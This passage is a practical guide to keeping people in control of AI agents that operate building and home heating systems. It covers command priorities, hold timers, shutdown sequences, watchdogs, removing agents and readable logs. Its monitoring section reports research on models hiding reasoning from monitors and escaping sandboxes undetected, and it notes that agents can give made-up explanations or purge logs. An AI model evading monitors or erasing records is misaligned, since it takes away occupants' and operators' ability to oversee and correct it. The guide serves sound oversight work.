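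These limits should be in the field controller because, if they were in the cloud, a fault there could both cause a bad command and remove the protection against it. The AI's account should not have permission to change them.

### Competing commands in the home

Home systems mostly follow the latest command. Matter, a standard that lets smart-home devices work with several companies' platforms, gives thermostats no equivalent of the 16 slots. Until recently, Matter thermostats typically carried out commands regardless of what the user had just done, according to *Matter 1.6 Delivers Smarter Thermostat Experiences and Stronger Device Intelligence* (Sikdar, 2026).

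By default, Home Assistant does not give a person's command priority over one from an automation or agent. It passes on commands as they arrive, so the device normally follows the last one. A household can add its own rules to change this.

KNX, a wired system common in European buildings, also generally follows the last command, though many KNX actuators have a lock or forced-control function that an installer can set up. Connecting different systems can remove a ranking that one of them had. For example, Siemens' controllers have a setting for equipment on EIB, the predecessor of KNX, that treats slots 7 to 16 as equals and follows the last command unless one in slots 1 to 5 blocks it. With that setting, a later command from an AI at slot 14 would replace an operator's command at slot 8.

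Suppose the agent in the shared house checks the heating every ten minutes and has instructions to save money. At 9:00 pm the lodger turns the bedroom radiator up from 16 to 20 °C. At 9:10 the agent turns it back down. Ten minutes of heating has barely warmed the room, so the lodger may think the radiator is broken. To keep it at 20 °C until 11:00 pm, the lodger would have to turn it up 12 times.

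### Keeping a person's choice in force

A hold period prevents this. When the lodger changes the setting, the hub starts a two-hour timer for that radiator and rejects the agent's commands to it until 11:00 pm. Another change by a person restarts the timer. The lodger could also keep a setting within the agreed range until morning.

Matter thermostats can have a hold of their own, but it may not stop an agent. Matter.js, a software library, reproduces the thermostat rules from version 1.5.1 of the standard. While a hold is on, the thermostat should keep its setpoint instead of following its internal schedule. If it supports timed holds, it calculates the end time as

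end of hold = current time + 60 × length of hold in minutes,

with times in seconds. The rules tell the thermostat to reject a new setpoint that is outside its limits, but they do not tell it to reject one because a hold is on. An agent's command could therefore replace the lodger's 20 °C with 16 °C, and the thermostat would then hold 16 °C.

An agent could check for a hold before sending a command. Google's *Thermostat device guide* lists the hold, its length and the source of the last setpoint change among the information that home automations can use. But this works only if the agent checks every time. A household that uses Home Assistant could enforce the hold by giving the agent access to a script instead of the thermostat. The script would check the timer and the temperature limits before passing on the agent's request.

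Matter 1.6, released in 2026, introduced suggestions as an alternative to direct commands. A platform recommends one of a thermostat's presets, and the thermostat decides whether to use it. Sikdar gives the example of a utility that wants to save energy while a home automation requests more cooling. If the homeowner has just adjusted the thermostat by hand, the thermostat can take that into account instead of following whichever request came last.

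The thermostat can also report why it didn't follow a suggestion. *Module thermostatsuggestionnotfollowingreason*, part of a software library's documentation, lists reasons such as an ongoing hold, conflicting suggestions and a response to a utility's request to reduce power. It is better for an AI agent to send suggestions than direct commands, but both the thermostat and the agent have to support this. An agent may still send direct commands to a thermostat that can receive suggestions.

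Matter thermostats have limits like those recommended for the office. A household can set a narrower range than the manufacturer's, and the thermostat must reject setpoints outside it. But an agent with broad access might be able to change the range or the thermostat's calibration, which adjusts the temperature reading. If the thermostat reads 2 °C too low, a limit of 22 °C will let the room reach 24 °C. The agent should not have permission to change the range or the calibration.

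Old commands can persist at home too. Schneider Electric's *Standalone setback schedule* warns that connecting one of its thermostats to Matter disables the thermostat's own schedule. If an agent then sets the thermostat to 16 °C and loses its connection, no internal schedule will raise the temperature in the morning. The household should put a schedule on the hub and check that it still runs when the agent is offline.

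The hold must also cover any equipment that the held device depends on. In the shared house, the agent could obey the hold on the lodger's radiator valve and still turn down the main thermostat. The boiler would stop, leaving the valve open but with no hot water passing through it. While a hold is active on any radiator, the hub should prevent the agent from turning the main thermostat down far enough to cut off that radiator's heat.

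## Switching off the AI while the building keeps running

A two-hour hold stops the AI from controlling one radiator. If the AI keeps making bad decisions, or its owner stops paying for it, people may want to remove it from the whole building. During the removal, the rooms still have to stay warm and ventilated, and people must be able to leave them safely.

### The shutdown sequence

Where conventional controls are still in place beneath the AI, as in both example buildings, people can remove it in six steps.

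| Step | On the office floor | In the shared house |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new commands | Someone presses the pause button, and the gateway rejects the optimiser's commands | Someone presses the hall button, and the hub rejects the agent's commands |
| 2. Clear the AI's standing commands | The gateway writes Null to slot 14 on all 20 setpoints | The hub cancels the temperatures and timers that the agent set |
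| 3. Start fallback control | The timetable in slot 15 takes over | The hub's heating schedule takes over |
| 4. Revoke credentials | The operator disables the optimiser's account | An adult removes the agent's login and permissions |
| 5. Remove or adopt its schedules | The operator deletes each one or takes responsibility for it | An adult does the same with its automations |
| 6. Confirm at the equipment | The operator checks dampers, the fan and room temperatures | Someone feels the radiators and tries the lights and locks |

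A pause needs only the first three steps.

Blocking the AI's commands comes first because the optimiser would otherwise refill the slots at its next run. Revoking the AI's credentials comes after clearing the slots because revoking leaves old commands in force and can make them harder to remove. On VOLTTRON, for example, a disabled AI might leave behind a reservation that stops other programs from resetting the device. Nothing can interrupt a high-priority reservation, or a low-priority one once its reserved time starts. A third kind gives way to a high-priority request after a grace period, 60 seconds by default, and the installer should allow the AI only this kind. If an attacker may have taken over the AI, the operator should revoke its credentials at the same time as blocking its commands.

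Before clearing slot 14, the operator should check that slot 15 holds a value for every room. If a room has no value there, the controller will use its stored default, which may be whatever the manufacturer set. The clearing program must also leave the other slots alone, because emptying all 16 could cancel a smoke-control command.

The value written to release control also matters. *Quiver* (2016) describes a system for running control experiments in a university building, which released its slot after each experiment and restored the original settings if something failed. The paper describes the release as writing "0", perhaps because the system's own software translated that into Null. An ordinary BACnet controller treats the number zero as a command, so an operator who copied this literally could set a room's heating to 0 °C.

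If the AI has replaced a field controller's logic, steps 2 and 3 have to change places. The conventional controller should start first, from the valve's current position so that the valve does not jump, and the AI's output should stop only after that.

The operator has to make the final check at the equipment because software can report success when nothing has changed, as Verush's test showed. But if four of the office's 20 setpoints had failed to clear, checking five rooms at random would miss all four 28% of the time. The operator should therefore read every setpoint on the screen first, then visit a few rooms to check whether the screen is right.

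None of these steps should depend on the AI's cooperation. If the AI has to switch itself off, the shutdown can fail whenever the AI is faulty, disconnected, given false information or pursuing a goal that the shutdown would interfere with.

The sequence belongs in the building's written emergency procedures. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and agencies in several other countries give similar advice to owners of critical infrastructure. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that owners plan how to bypass or replace an AI, and that their contracts give the operator control over disabling AI features. The guidance is voluntary, but its definition of operational technology includes building management, fire control and door access systems. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the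 skills to run equipment without it. The timetable may also still have last year's opening hours if nobody has used it for a year.

### Choosing safe states

Stopping the AI is much less serious than losing a controller or the electricity supply, and the equipment may need to respond differently to each. The responses below are common, but local codes or the building's design may require others.

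| Function | If only the AI stops | If the controller or power fails |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | Follows the timetable, with a minimum temperature | The valve opens fully or partly to protect pipes from frost |
| Cooling | Follows the timetable | The valve closes |
| Ventilation | Follows the timetable, with minimum fresh air while anyone is there | The fan stops and the outdoor-air damper closes |
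| Smoke control | Does not change | Follows the fire design, usually with backup power |
| Door locks | Existing keys, cards and codes still work | People can get out; the outside may stay locked |
| Lifts | Answer their buttons as usual | The brake holds the car; a backup supply, if there is one, takes it to a floor |

A spring usually moves a valve or damper to its safe position when the power fails. Some electric actuators have no spring and stay where they are, so the installer should cut the power to an actuator and see whether it moves to the safe position.

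A safe state can still leave a room uncomfortable. Micropelt's radiator valve actuator generates electricity from the radiator's heat. According to Micropelt's *Forced Heating*, when the actuator's stored voltage falls below 2.2 volts, it opens the valve to 50%, or leaves the valve alone if it is already open wider. It then turns off its radio and motor until it has recharged. This helps prevent frost damage, but the room may overheat, and nobody can correct that through an app while the radio is off. The open valve protects the pipes only if the boiler and pump are still sending hot water through it.

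Smoke control has no single safe state, because one fan may have to extract smoke while another stays off, depending on where the fire is. The AI should therefore have no permission to command smoke control equipment, and switching the AI off should not affect how that equipment runs. The shutdown sequence shouldn't reset safety devices either. If a freezestat has stopped the supply fan, a person should find the cause before resetting the freezestat by hand.

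The designer has to choose between a fail-safe electric lock, which opens when it loses power, and a fail-secure one, which stays locked from the outside. Either way, people inside must be able to leave without a card, code or app. When only the AI stops, a lock should keep its current position. A "reset all devices" command in the shared house would be dangerous if it unlocked the front door.

An AI may reasonably choose where empty lifts wait, but the lift's own controller should run the doors, motor and brake. Cutting the power is a poor way to stop a moving lift because it can trap people between floors. Mushkani's fallback for electricity shortages exempts lifts and clinics from power cuts for similar reasons. Under the proposal, service is meant to get worse gradually when the AI stops, rather than shut down suddenly.

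### How long heating can wait

If the fallback also fails, the building cools along the curve described earlier for the shared house. Suppose the office floor starts at 21 °C, it is 0 °C outside, and the time constant τ is 50 hours, which is plausible for a heavy, well-insulated building. After four hours the temperature is 21 × exp(−4/50), or 19.4 °C, so the floor has lost about 1.6 °C. Rearranging the equation gives the time the floor takes to cool from a starting temperature T_0 to a chosen limit:

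t = τ × ln((T_0 − T_out) / (T_limit − T_out)).

For a limit of 5 °C, this is 50 × ln(21/5), or about 72 hours. If it were −10 °C outside, it would take 36 hours.

A typical house has less time. With a time constant of nine hours, it loses 7.5 °C after four hours without heating and reaches 5 °C after 13 hours. Pipes in an outside wall or an unheated loft could freeze sooner.

People can estimate their building's time constant by turning the heating off on a cold night. If it is 0 °C outside, a building with a time constant of 50 hours takes about 2.4 hours to cool from 21 to 20 °C, and one with a time constant of nine hours takes 26 minutes. Air cools faster than walls at first, so a test of several hours is more reliable than a short one.

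An operator therefore has time to work through the shutdown sequence carefully, even if a mistake leaves the heating off for an hour.

### Functions that cannot wait

Ventilation allows much less time. A seated adult breathes out roughly 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour, so ten people in a closed 60-cubic-metre meeting room would raise the concentration by about 3,000 parts per million an hour. Starting from 600 parts per million, the room would pass the 1,000 limit in Mushkani's fallback after eight minutes. That level is a sign of stale air rather than an immediate danger, but people should open the door or leave long before the room gets cold.

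Some moving equipment has to be stopped without even a few seconds' delay. A lift door closing at 0.3 metres a second travels 60 centimetres in two seconds. A sensor connected directly to the door's controller has to stop the door, because a signal sent through a cloud service could arrive too late.

Language models are particularly unsuitable for this work. Neubauer and colleagues found that agents in HVAC research took from seconds to minutes to respond, whereas some dampers need adjusting within seconds. Starting or stopping large chillers, which make cold water for air conditioning, can take several minutes. Language models also have reliability problems, and CISA advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

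### How DeepMind and Trane handed back control

Google, its AI company DeepMind and Trane tested a system that could return control to conventional equipment automatically. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two chiller plants. One cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

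The AI learned from the results of earlier actions, a method called reinforcement learning. Every five minutes it chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Engineers and building managers gave it 59 constraints on those settings and 24 on the resulting measurements.

The AI could guarantee that its settings obeyed the first group by discarding any combination that broke a rule. The constraints on measurements were harder because they depended on what the plant would do next. Ten neural networks predicted the result of each of up to 100,000 possible actions. For an upper limit u, the AI kept an action only if

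μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction and σ measures how much the networks disagreed. An action could thus fail because its predicted result was too high or because the prediction was too uncertain. The AI usually chose the remaining action with the best energy score, but 5% of the time it explored a promising action whose results were less certain.

The AI handed control back to the plant's conventional rules if no action remained, if a software fault prevented it from producing one, or if it violated a constraint by more than the allowed amount. The researchers and Trane could also stop it by hand, and after that a Trane operator had to flip a switch before it could resume. The plant ran on the conventional rules by default, so the AI's recommendations had no effect until the operator enabled them.

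Sometimes the AI had no permitted action because people had written conflicting constraints, not because the plant was in danger, and the team had to work out which constraints to relax. A building manager who relaxes a constraint should record why, because otherwise relaxing them could become an easy way to keep the AI running.

The chiller plants used about 9% less energy under the AI than under the conventional controllers at one site, and 13% less at the other. Each trial lasted three months, as the weather changed between warm and cool, so the results do not cover a full year. The figures also exclude the buildings' other energy use.

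The researchers switched between the two methods every day to compare them fairly, so the fallback ran on alternate days and the team would have noticed quickly if it had stopped working. They left the first two hours after each switch out of the comparison because the previous controller's decisions were still affecting the plant. For the same reason, an operator who judges the fallback within minutes of starting it may be seeing the effects of the AI's last decisions.

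A fallback can also keep some of the savings. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes a trial at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where an optimiser controlled four rooftop units on two storeys of an office building. A separate program screened its setpoints before they reached the equipment. Over 31 days of mostly mild weather, the units used about 40% less energy. Engineers later wrote ordinary rules that imitated the optimiser by adjusting the supply air according to the outdoor temperature. A manager who plans to remove an AI could search its records for similar patterns before losing access to them.

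### A minimum package for language models

Neubauer and colleagues propose six requirements for any language model that works on heating and ventilation. It should base its answers on trusted documents and data from the building, and people should review anything related to safety before it takes effect. Engineers should set fixed safety limits outside the model and provide either a fallback controller or an operator override that works when the model is unavailable. The system should log the model's inputs and outputs and when people overruled it. Someone should also test the model for its intended task on real building data.

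Requiring either a fallback or an override is too lenient for a model that controls equipment. An override helps only if somebody is there to use it, so a building that is empty at night also needs an automatic fallback.

For models that do more than advise, Neubauer and colleagues also call for software that enforces limits, a fixed fallback controller and independent monitoring of sensors. They conclude that current prototypes have none of these, but elsewhere they credit one study with a defined fallback and another with enforced constraints. At best, the published prototypes have some of the protections they need.

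### Watchdogs

The 35-minute timer in the office's field controllers is a watchdog, a timer that starts fallback control when the AI's regular signal stops.

The longest delay occurs when the AI fails just after sending a signal:

longest delay = timer limit + time between checks + time to switch over.

If the field controllers check their timers once a minute and take another minute to switch over, the longest delay on the office floor is 37 minutes. With a time constant of 50 hours, the floor would cool by less than 0.3 °C even if the AI's last command had turned the heating off.

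But if that command closed the meeting room's damper, ten people could raise the carbon dioxide level by about 1,850 parts per million in the same time. The field controller therefore needs to enforce a fixed minimum airflow whether or not the watchdog has acted.

Factories use much shorter limits. *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric for Near-Real-Time, Cloud-Replicated Closed-Loop Manufacturing Process Control* (2026) describes a production system that sends a signal every one or two seconds and rejects readings that are too old. If the signal stops or too many readings are missing, the machine's local controller takes over. The platform cannot override the machine's safety interlocks. Limits this short would be unnecessary for controlling room temperature and could cause many false alarms.

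The fallback should run inside the building. *IOGRUCloud* (2026), which describes seven years of climate control at more than 30 indoor growing facilities, reports that sites kept running normally through hours or days without internet because all their control ran locally.

The system that keeps the building running should also run separately from the AI. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes a camera that monitors fruit flies in a laboratory with the help of an AI agent. During development, someone stopped a live-video service while working on a dashboard. The camera's recording program depended on that service, so it stopped too, and the researchers lost 51 hours of images before anyone noticed. They then gave the recording its own supervised program. In a later 26-day run, the agent was logged out for 11 days, but the camera kept recording.

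An operator could make the same mistake by shutting down a computer that runs both the AI and the building's timetable. The laboratory's other remedy would help here. The camera regularly reports that it is working, so a missing report alerts the researchers to a fault. A building's fallback controller could likewise report to the operator every morning.

### The cost of false trips

A shorter timer limit starts the fallback sooner, but a few lost signals can then switch off an AI that is working properly. Suppose 1% of the office optimiser's signals are lost at random, each false trip keeps the AI off for eight hours, and the AI normally saves 15% of the floor's energy.

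| Timer limit | Missed signals it tolerates | False trips | Share of yearly energy wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | None | About 265 a year | 3.6% |
| 35 minutes | One in a row | 3 or 4 a year | 0.05% |
| 50 minutes | Two in a row | One in 29 years | Almost none |

The 35-minute limit is a good compromise for heating. Real networks tend to lose several signals at once, so trips would probably be more common than in the table. But a long interruption would also block the AI's commands, and the fallback should take over in that case.

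A false trip can do more harm when it affects large equipment. In the trials that Luo and colleagues describe, a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. If a false trip made the fallback stop a chiller, the plant might have to wait to restart it, even if the AI's signal returned a minute later. Losing a 13% saving for two hours wastes about as much energy as the plant uses in 16 minutes. The extra wear and the warm rooms may matter more, especially if they lead someone to disable the watchdog.

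After a communication fault, the controllers could let the AI resume control automatically once its signal has been steady for an hour. Without that wait, an unreliable connection could keep switching the equipment between two sets of commands. If a person stopped the AI, or it broke a safety limit, a person should decide when it resumes control.

### Removing an agent from Google Home

If one adult removes an outside app through their own account page, Google leaves the other adult's link in place. To remove the app from the whole home, an adult opens the Google Home app, taps their profile picture, and chooses "Home settings" and then "Linked apps". They then select the app and tap "Unlink home & remove access". On the same page, they can also unlink one person or one controller. Anyone who manages several homes has to check each one.

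An agent that connects through Home MCP also has credentials in a Google developer project. The household should delete those as well, then ask the agent to turn on a lamp. If the lamp comes on, the agent still has access to the home's devices.

Removing an app's access to the home or the devices can also affect automations. Google warns that those the app created will "no longer run as expected". That wording leaves it unclear whether they will fail completely or carry out only some of their actions. If an automation that turns up the heating at 6 am fails, the household could wake to a cold house.

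The adults should therefore open the Automations tab before unlinking the app. The tab lists the automations that outside apps have created and the name of each app. The adults can recreate the useful ones under their own account and delete the originals. Pressing the play button runs an automation immediately and shows whether it worked, but somebody should watch any device it moves.

### Removing an agent from Home Assistant

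In Home Assistant, an adult opens "Settings", then "Devices & services", and selects Model Context Protocol. They open the three-dot menu beside the entry, choose "Delete" and confirm. Home Assistant may then prompt them to restart, or to choose whether to remove or keep the application credentials. Somebody who wants to remove the agent permanently should remove the credentials.

Home Assistant is the server, so deleting the integration disconnects every agent that uses it. To remove only one agent, the household has to end that agent's login. This is easier if each agent has its own account, which an adult can disable without locking anyone else out. Deleting the connection in Claude or ChatGPT is also worthwhile, but the household should not rely on another company's app to cut off access to its own system.

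Home Assistant's removal instructions do not mention the automations an agent has created or login tokens, which let a program reconnect without a password. An adult should revoke any tokens the agent has and assume that its automations will keep running. A morning heating routine could therefore fail after someone removes the agent from Google Home, but continue for years on Home Assistant.

### Dealing with leftover automations

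The agent in the shared house can no longer control the stair light, but it may have written an automation for that light while it had full access. A household that uses Home Assistant might find the following.

| Automation the agent left | What to do |
|---|---|
| Raises the heating to 19 °C at 6 am | Adopt it, under an adult's name |
| Lowers the heating to 16 °C when both adults leave | Rewrite it so that it also checks for the lodger and child |
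| Turns off the stair light at 11 pm | Delete it, because someone may be on the stairs |
| Lowers the blinds at noon | Ask the people who use the rooms |
| Sends a message to an outside web address when the front door opens | Delete it, and find out who received the messages |

Adopting an automation means that a named adult understands it, agrees to maintain it and knows how to stop it. That adult should check what triggers it, which devices it controls and whether it needs the agent to finish its work. An automation that relies on the agent to choose a temperature may still start each morning once the agent is off, but leave the heating unchanged because it receives no temperature.

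Copying an automation without deleting the original can cause trouble later. If someone changes the heating start time in the copy from 6 am to 7 am, the original will still turn the heating on at 6 am.

The household should also look for scripts, timers and extra accounts that the agent created, including any on a device maker's own service. Waiting to see whether anything still runs is unreliable, because some automations run only at weekends, and one triggered by frost may not run until January.

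## Keeping records that occupants can read and check

When a forgotten automation runs in January, someone may wake up in a cold bedroom and not know why. A good log would show that person what changed, who or what commanded it, what data the command was based on, who gave permission, and how to undo it. They shouldn't have to ask the person who set up the system, who may be asleep or may have caused the problem.

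### A log entry for 2:00 am

Suppose the lodger turned the bedroom radiator up to 20 °C at 11:15 pm. The two-hour hold ended at 1:15 am, and at 2:00 am the outside agent turned the radiator down to 16 °C. The hub's entry could look like this.

| Question | What the hub stores | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Device, old and new values, time, and the device's reply | Lodger's radiator valve, from 20 to 16 °C at 2:00:03 am; valve reported 16 °C at 2:00:05 am |
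| Who or what commanded it? | Program, account and route | Outside agent, through its own account and MCP |
| On what data? | Readings the program fetched, and when | Bedroom at 19.6 °C at 1:59 am; no access to motion sensors |
| With whose permission? | Who granted access, when, and within what limits | One of the adults, on 3 October; heating from 16 to 22 °C |
| How can someone undo it? | The nearest control, and what happens next | Turn the knob on the valve, which holds for two hours; the schedule sets 19 °C at 6 am |

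Few people want to read a table at two in the morning, so the app could show one sentence, such as "The outside agent turned your heating down to 16 °C at 2:00 am; turn the valve to change it", and show the rest when the occupant taps it.

The device's reply needs its own field because software can report success when nothing has changed. The hub should also log commands it rejects. If the agent had tried to turn the radiator down at midnight, during the hold, the lodger would have felt no difference. But the household could see from a string of rejected commands that the agent keeps trying to override people's choices.

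### What BACnet can record

On the office floor, BACnet can supply part of the entry, because a controller can store the source and time of the latest command in each slot. Under rules quoted in an official ASHRAE interpretation (2024), the source shown for a value is the one stored with the slot in force, or "None" if every slot is empty. In the earlier meeting-room example, when the operator released the override, the source shown would have changed to the optimiser, with a time of 2:15 pm beside it, and anyone who looked could have seen the problem.

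BACnet identifies the source of an action as a device, an object inside a device or a network address, but never as a person. If the operator and a visiting technician use the same workstation, their actions appear under the same source, so the workstation needs its own record of who logged in.

These properties also keep only the latest command. The optimiser overwrites its entry for each room 96 times a day, so by morning the command it wrote at 2:00 am is gone. Many buildings keep trend logs, which store the history of a value and show when a setpoint fell, but not what lowered it.

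BACnet has an audit log for that purpose. According to Chipkin's *What the Audit Reporter Object Is*, the 2024 edition of the standard describes an object that reports operations as they happen, and a separate log stores the reports. The installer chooses which operations to report and can limit them to a range of priority slots, which could easily cause trouble. If the range covers only slots 1 to 8, the log will contain every override by the operator but none of the AI's commands at slot 14.

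Products may not support the audit log yet. According to Chipkin's *What the Audit Log Object Is*, the company's own BACnet software includes the audit log object but does not yet fill it with records, a feature the company still plans to add. Chipkin is only one supplier, but buyers from other suppliers should ask to see a test command appear in the log before paying for the feature.

Until then, the gateway can keep the record, because all of the optimiser's commands pass through it. At 500 bytes each, 1,920 commands a day come to about 350 MB a year, which is easy to store. But the gateway won't record changes a technician makes by plugging a laptop straight into a field controller.

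### What home platforms record

Since September 2026, selecting a line in Home Assistant's activity log opens the whole chain of events behind it. As Nijhof describes it, the chain starts with a person, a schedule, a change of state, an outside service or a restart, then lists any automations or scripts involved and ends at the device, with times to the millisecond.

The name at the start of the chain depends on which account the agent uses. An outside agent signs in through a Home Assistant account, so if one of the adults connects it with their own, the log may show that adult turning down the lodger's heating at 2:00 am when the agent did it. It is better to give the agent its own clearly named account. According to Home Assistant's *Activity*, changes made through such an account appear under "Integrations", and changes with no known cause appear under "Other".

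According to the same page, the activity log leaves out numerical sensors, such as temperature and power, because they change so often. To find out how warm the bedroom was when the agent acted, the lodger has to open a separate history screen and match the times.

Home Assistant keeps detailed history for ten days by default, and after that only hourly figures for certain sensors, according to its *History*. A lodger who comes back from a fortnight's holiday would find no trace of the 2:00 am command. The hourly figures can also hide short events. A room that spends 50 minutes at 20 °C and ten at 17 °C averages 19.5 °C, which looks normal.

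Google Home has an event history too. A household can check how well the history identifies an agent by asking the agent to turn on a lamp, then looking at what the app shows as the cause.

### Where the trail breaks

The largest gap in the record is between a person's instruction and the command the hub receives. When an agent uses one of its tools, Home Assistant receives the tool's name, the values to set, an identifier and some context about the request, but there is no field for the agent's reason. An older copy of Home Assistant's code left the fields for the user's prompt and device blank for outside agents. The agent's provider keeps the conversation that led to the command. The adult who connected the agent can probably read it there, but the lodger can't.

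The log may also not show who wrote an automation. If the agent wrote a rule in October that lowers the heating at 2:00 am, the log will link a cold bedroom in January to the rule, but not necessarily to the agent. The household can put the author's name in the rule's title. It can also use Home Assistant's *Log activity* feature to have the automation add its own message to the log, though the message may be wrong if whoever wrote it is unreliable.

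In the forum thread *WTH logbook entries `turned X triggered by service homeassistant.turn_X` without details*, one reply points out that the hub can detect when someone uses its own screen or when one of its automations runs. When a change happens outside the hub, because someone presses a switch on the device or another company's service changes it, the hub registers only the new state. If an agent turned on the oven through the oven maker's service, the hub's log would therefore show that the oven came on but not why.

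The recorded cause may be wrong. A user in *Work with "Triggered by" in automations* pressed a wall switch to turn off a light one second after an automation had turned it on, and the history listed the automation as the cause of both changes. Another user suspected a faulty device and asked for proof, so this may not be a general bug.

An agent with full access could also damage the log. Home Assistant's *Purge Recorder entities* describes an action that deletes a chosen device's history, immediately by default. The agent might use it without bad intentions, for example if somebody asked it to free up disk space. Limiting the agent to the Device control tools should prevent this. The household can also regularly export the log to a place the agent can't access.

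### Asking the agent why

The lodger could ask the agent why it turned the heating down. The answer might be useful, but the model generates it after the event. The agent might reply that the bedroom was empty, but the log shows that it had no access to a motion sensor, so it could not have detected whether anyone was there.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this is often a better clue to why they acted than an explanation given afterwards. Developers commonly use a second model to read the reasoning and check it for problems. But this method is becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

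According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take about six minutes. Deciding to turn down a radiator is far easier than solving these problems, so an agent could do it without writing down its reasons.

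Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. They acknowledge measuring this indirectly, through how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write.

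Records of actions have limits too. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

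A complete list of actions does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem, but it is much better evidence than the agent's account, because the hub writes the list and people can compare it with the equipment. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI is doing from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence. In a building, that other evidence includes the state of the equipment, such as a cold radiator in a bedroom.

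AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts understanding an incident afterwards as part of oversight. The agent's explanation is worth keeping for that purpose. It should go in a separate field labelled "reason given by the agent", with the time the agent gave it, so that nobody mistakes it for something the hub observed.

An engineer can check the office optimiser more strictly by rerunning its calculations, if the gateway saves the prices, temperature limits, sensor readings and software version behind each setpoint. With the tariff used earlier, for example, the software should cool the rooms just before the price rises. If it warmed them instead, the engineer would know to look for a fault or for a limit that forced the change. Rerunning works less well as a check on language models, because their responses vary.

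### Do residents understand the system?

Little evidence exists on this, and most of it concerns how people feel. For *User Involvement in Training Smart Home Agents*, Sieger, Hermann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 303 people in Germany, who watched animated videos of a man teaching a smart home to control his lights. In one video, he told the system what he was doing, such as watching television, and in another he told it only whether it had got the lights right.

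People rated both methods as easy to understand, at 4.15 and 4.22 out of 5. They felt the right-or-wrong method gave them slightly more control, at 3.86 against 3.66. This surprised the researchers, because that method gives people less idea of how the system uses what they tell it.

The researchers then had people spend time in a prototype smart home and teach it to recognise their activities. Afterwards, the participants felt more in control and thought they understood the AI better. But this was a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden person does work that the participants attribute to the machine, so their feeling of understanding doesn't show that they knew how the system worked.

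Neither result shows that a resident could work out why the heating went down. The survey also recruited people online, and 49% of them already had smart-home technology, so they may have been more comfortable with it than the average lodger. Earlier work by Sieger and colleagues describes a design that lets residents ask why something happened and get a causal answer. A hub could produce such an answer directly from the fields of its log, without a language model. The household could test whether this helps by showing the lodger the 2:00 am entry and asking who turned the heating down and how to turn it back up. This would reveal much more than asking whether the entry seems clear.

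### Checking the log against the building

The log covers only what the hub knows, so people need some ways of checking it that don't involve the hub.

An electricity meter can reveal large loads. A 1.5 kW heater on a smart plug adds 0.75 kWh to a half-hourly reading, which stands out in a house that uses perhaps 0.1 kWh while everyone is asleep. A 5-watt camera adds only 0.0025 kWh, too little to distinguish from the fridge and the chargers, but a plug-in meter can measure it separately. Neither meter helps much with the lodger's radiator, which runs on hot water from the boiler, but occupants can check the heating by touching the radiator or reading a cheap thermometer with its own display.

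For cameras, the home's router is more useful, because many routers can show how much data each device sends. Video at 2 megabits per second comes to about 900 MB an hour, while an idle camera may send very little, so the difference is obvious even if encryption hides the pictures. But a camera can store video and upload it later, so an hour with little traffic doesn't show that it wasn't recording. Motion sensors send too little data for this method, and some reach the hub by a separate radio that the router can't see. The household should also leave people's phones and laptops out of any traffic monitoring, or it will end up with a record of everyone's internet use.

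The best way to turn off a sensor is one that visitors can see. A closed lens cover blocks a camera's view, whatever its app shows, but the camera may have a microphone that stays on. A mute switch that disconnects the microphone is more trustworthy than a mute icon. An unlit indicator light is good evidence that a camera is off only if the camera cannot get power without lighting it, because software could turn off any other kind of indicator light. Unplugging a device turns it off unless it has a battery.

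Office workers can't usually unplug a sensor in the ceiling, so the operator would have to provide a cover or a visible switch. Other checks are easier. For example, workers can tell without a login whether the fan is running by looking at a ribbon tied to an air vent.

### Who may read the log

A log detailed enough to explain the 2:00 am change also shows that the lodger was awake at 11:15 pm. If the log also covers the lights and the front door, ten days of entries will show when each person sleeps and when the house is empty, which would be useful to a burglar or an abusive former partner.

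Home Assistant can hide a device from the activity log, but the setting hides it from every user, including the person who most needs to see it. The data also stays in the database. A household could stop recording the device altogether, but a lodger, for example, would then have no evidence about the heating.

It is better to record the AI's actions in detail and people's actions only in outline. When the lodger changes something in their own bedroom, "changed by hand" is enough. The hub needs to keep a sensor reading in the log only if a program used it to make a decision. If the reading reveals something personal, such as a lack of movement in the bedroom, only the person who sleeps there should see it.

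Keeping the AI's commands for 40 days is reasonable because people can then compare them with a monthly energy bill. Home Assistant's retention setting applies to every device, so raising it to 40 days would also keep records of bedroom lights and motion for that long. To avoid this, the household can use the same deletion feature that makes an agent dangerous. The feature accepts a list of devices and a number of days to keep, so a weekly automation could delete older light and motion records. The system keeps hourly statistics indefinitely, so the household needs to deal with them separately when a lodger moves out.

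Sieger and colleagues mention a field study in which people accepted activity logging on smartphones as long as they controlled what it covered and could delete the logs later. In a shared house, an unlimited right to delete would let one adult erase the evidence that the AI had been cutting the lodger's heat. People could delete records of their own actions at any time, but records of the AI's actions only after the 40 days are up. Someone who needs evidence of abuse should export a copy before then, if they can do so safely.

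The two buildings could share out access as follows, within whatever the law allows.

| Reader | What they can see | What they can't see |
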